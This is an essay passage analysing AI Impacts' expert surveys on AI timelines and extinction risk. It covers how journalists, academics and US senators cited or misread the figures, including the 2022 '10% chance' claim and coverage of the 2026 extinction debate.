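A 50% date after 2047 leaves some probability for 2026, so one early arrival can't show that the whole forecast was wrong. But the order of the dates was a mistake whatever happened in 2026, because respondents put this task after HLMI, which by definition includes it. When AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work.

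Older forecasts had a more mixed record. Zhang and colleagues checked which milestones from the 2016 survey had been met by January 2022. Respondents had given AI a 50% chance of beating humans at Atari games by late 2033 and a 50% chance of winning at poker by mid-2021. AI reached the Atari milestone in 2020 and the poker milestone in 2019. Only months before DeepMind announced that it had reached the Atari milestone, respondents to the 2019 survey still put it in 2024.

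Other milestones came later than forecast. The 2016 respondents gave an even chance that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by about the middle of 2020, but it hadn't done so by the start of 2022. Overall, their forecasts implied that about four milestones would be met by then, and only two were. That difference could have been due to chance, so the forecasts for those years showed no clear bias towards dates that were too late.

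Even whether AI has already met a milestone can be hard to decide. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari milestone as met in 2020, but in 2023 AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to build a payment-processing website before it could beat professional testers at every Atari game. The respondents may not have heard of DeepMind's result, or they may have taken "all Atari games" more literally than Zhang and colleagues did.

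More recent forecasts by other groups have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey on how well AI would do on a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% accuracy in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

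The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and also found that AI experts expected too little progress, though superforecasters and the public were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found that where experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts tended to predict more progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who gives weight to risk estimates to prefer those of forecasting specialists to those of AI experts. If Todd's scoring is right, following that advice would have made forecasts of recent AI progress worse.

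## How the press and policymakers have used the results

### A plane with a 10% chance of crashing

In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a guest essay for the *New York Times*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) reported that "over 700 top academics and researchers" had answered a survey about AI risk in 2022, and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction, or similarly severe disempowerment, from future AI systems. They compared this to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say it has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. They concluded that companies should not push systems as powerful as GPT-4 into people's lives faster than societies can safely absorb them.

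Their source was the 2022 ESPAI, which 738 people took. Three of its questions dealt with outcomes like extinction, and far fewer people answered each one. The medians below come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the counts come from Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023).

| Question in 2022 | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
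| Chance that the long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 162 | 10% |

The essay's figure matches the last row, where 81 of the 162 people gave 10% or more, but Harari and colleagues attributed it to the whole sample. They also left out the question's wording about human inability to control AI, so their description is closer to the question with a 5% median. They described the respondents as "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", although AI Impacts had invited people who published at either of two conferences in 2021, regardless of employer.

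The essay's number was about right, but its description of who gave it and which question they were answering was wrong. The answers to the first question would have supported nearly the same point. On that question, 48% of a much larger group of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, though they were told to assume that HLMI will exist.

Hardly anyone would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, so correcting the figure from 10% to 5% wouldn't change the comparison's point. The comparison has other problems. Engineers can inspect a plane they have built, while the respondents were guessing about machines that didn't exist. Sundin likened this to asking the Wright brothers about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet. The comparison also leaves out AI's possible benefits. On average, respondents gave extremely good outcomes a 24% chance and extremely bad ones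 14%.

### The charge of a 4% response rate

The claim that half of AI researchers put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% or more spread quickly. Harris repeated it in a popular talk, and the physicist Max Tegmark repeated it in *TIME*. Sundin objected that only 162 of the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted had answered the question, "a response rate of 4 percent".

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also checked the claim in a 2023 blog post. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted Mitchell's count of 81 people. Weiss-Blatt called the claim false and asked the *New York Times* and *TIME* to correct it.

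Grace responds to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' FAQ, saying that most people who didn't answer a given question never saw it, because AI Impacts assigns questions at random.

Grace is right about the response rate. By Sundin's method, AI Impacts could have raised the rate by dropping the other versions of the question, even if no more people took part. Non-response bias depends instead on the share of people who took the survey at all, which was 17%.

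The small number of answers causes a different problem, which is random error. If half of a random group of 162 people give a certain answer, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{162}}\approx 0.039$$

or about 4 percentage points. The share among all respondents could therefore easily be anywhere from 42% to 58%. That is precise enough to show that a high estimate was common, but not to settle whether the median is 5% or 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from one to the other when a few people change sides. If 48% of all respondents would have given 10% or more, a random group of 162 would still have about one chance in three of containing at least half who did.

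Months before the essay, Grace had offered much the same explanation in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The summary noted that different people had answered the two questions and that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts also suggested the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general category it belongs to. This second explanation looks better now, because the question about losing control again had a 10% median in 2023, when the sample was much larger.

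Grace's defence is weaker for 2022 than for 2023, because more people dropped out partway through the survey. Only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the broad question, and 311 answered one of the two narrower ones. Random assignment probably doesn't account for all the missing answers.

The critics are right that the claim is based on answers from 162 people, not "over 700", and that its promoters chose the question with the higher median. Saying "half of AI researchers" also extends a result about respondents to the whole profession. But Weiss-Blatt's complaint that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey is out of date, because the 2025 journal article covers the 2022 wave.

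Sundin showed how easily someone could pick numbers that make researchers look optimistic instead. Of the 559 people who answered the broad question, 110 put the chance of extremely good outcomes at 50% or more, and 50 did so for extremely bad outcomes. Sundin suggested a mock headline saying that researchers who expect AI to turn out well outnumber the pessimists two to one.

### The headlines of January 2024

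When AI Impacts released the 2023 results, most coverage was about the 5% median. Scientific American described the headlines as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. That is a tolerable summary of a median, but it makes the researchers sound as though they had agreed on a figure. It also leaves out "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which people could survive.

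Several outlets made further mistakes when they explained the number:

- In Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, the 5% became the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The median for the question about losing control was 10%. Gizmodo did quote the researchers' warning that expert predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.
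- Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance". The majority in question, 58%, had given extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. Semafor also described the 58% as those who agreed that AI could have catastrophic consequences, but someone who answered 1% would agree with that too.
- IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) described 5% as the "average estimate". Most readers take an average to be the mean, which was 9% for extremely bad outcomes.

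The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) correctly included "or greater" in its headline. It also repeated Grace's remark to New Scientist that the exact percentage matters less than the fact that most researchers don't think the risk is tiny. But it wrongly gave 2047 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of beating humans at all 39 tasks in the survey. That date is the forecast for HLMI, and respondents expected AI to manage most of the 39 tasks much sooner.

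Readers can also easily mistake a median probability of 5% for the share of researchers who expect extinction. If five researchers in a hundred were sure that AI would cause extinction and the other 95 ruled it out, the median would be 0%. The actual answers were much more spread out. In 2022 a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, nearly half gave it at least 10%, and 9% gave it at least 50%. A headline with room for two numbers would do better to give the shares who answered 0% and at least 10% than to give the median.

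### Which date gets repeated

Academic authors have also been selective, mostly about timing. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey's preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers of those six would learn that researchers expect human-level AI around 2047, but not that the same survey produced a date of 2116 for automating every job.

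Seven articles are too few to measure the imbalance precisely, but careless reading is unlikely to explain it, because the survey paper's abstract contains both dates. HLMI may have seemed the more natural definition, or its earlier date may have suited the articles' arguments.

Eleven of the 20 articles cited the survey without any of its numbers, including one about the US government's ability to respond to AI-related threats to national security. Another of the 20, a white paper from the standards arm of the engineering body IEEE, used only the forecasts for two tasks, building a payment-processing site and fine-tuning a language model. An article on technology regulation used only the extinction result. So a high citation count doesn't mean many people have relied on the forecasts.

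### What senators heard

The US Senate's AI Insight Forums are a likely place to find any influence the survey had on American policy. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held these meetings with outside experts in 2023. The eighth, on 6 December, was about long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". AI Impacts hadn't yet published the 2023 results, but the 2022 results had been public for over a year.

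In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer recalled the open letter that had asked for a six-month pause in AI development. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He added that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year now thought human-level AI was much closer than they had previously believed. Neither cited the AI Impacts survey, although 58% of its 2022 respondents had rated the problem described in Russell's own argument about AI risk as very important or among the most important in the field.

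The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio used an even smaller sample in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), reporting that three winners of the Turing Award, himself included, expected human-level AI within a few years to a few decades. In *Written statement* (2023), Malo Bourgon wrote only that "a growing number" of researchers thought it increasingly likely within ten years. Bourgon ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which housed AI Impacts, so he almost certainly knew of the survey. But he was arguing that extinction is the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI without first learning to align it, and the survey's median risk estimate of 5% would not have supported that argument.

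On the sceptical side, Omaar (2023), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, cited a 2020 survey, not run by AI Impacts, about which existential risk scenarios experts find plausible. Omaar used it to argue that policymakers first need to understand how a catastrophe could happen. AI Impacts' extinction questions can't help much with that, because they don't ask respondents how extinction would happen.

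These were only some of the participants listed in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office. But Tegmark had done the same at an earlier forum that October. His *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) left out the claim he had made in *TIME* and cited warnings from the heads of AI companies instead.

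Advocates probably found named people more persuasive than anonymous survey respondents, and their proposals didn't depend on an estimate of the risk. Bengio and Russell both wanted to require developers to show that their systems are safe. A legislator can support that rule without deciding whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 10%.

### A central bank paper

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites the survey in its introduction as an example of a project that collects predictions about AI's capabilities. It quotes none of the survey's dates or probabilities there, so it has no caveats about them to include. A notice in the paper states that the views in it are not necessarily those of the bank.

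Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for their own forecasts. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked them what each would do to the economy. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance. They expected the share of American adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if progress is rapid.

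Their most important finding for anyone planning around 2047 is that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they had different views of how soon such AI would arrive. Even a reliable date for HLMI would therefore leave most of that disagreement unsettled.

There is no known case of a government changing a decision because of AI Impacts' surveys, though they may have had undocumented influence. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of the 2022 survey, including five in the *New York Times* and a *Politico* article calling for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety". Officials presumably read such articles, but that does not show that the survey changed what any of them did.

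### The extinction debate of September 2026

Extinction risk from AI became a much bigger public issue in the United States in September 2026, and the probability estimates again came from individuals. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a resignation post in which the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon accused AI labs of "gambling with our lives" drew over 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

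Axios set Hubinger's estimate beside those of the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%), Elon Musk (as high as 20%) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (25% that things go "really, really badly"). It didn't mention the survey. These figures don't measure the same thing, since Hubinger's covers ten years and Amodei's isn't limited to extinction. They also come from people who are famous for their warnings or their companies, so they can't show how common such views are among AI researchers. Researchers can at least try to estimate that by surveying a defined list of invitees.

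One source in a companion Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), dismissed estimates of this kind as "gut feeling". Axios also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the point that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Researchers can test that judgement because it concerns existing systems, whereas AI Impacts asks about systems that may be decades away.

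Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Axios linked the growing alarm in Washington to warnings from inside AI labs.

Axios also revived the plane analogy, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This version fits better than the 2023 one because Hubinger works for a company that is building the technology, while most of the 162 respondents behind the original figure had only published in the same field.
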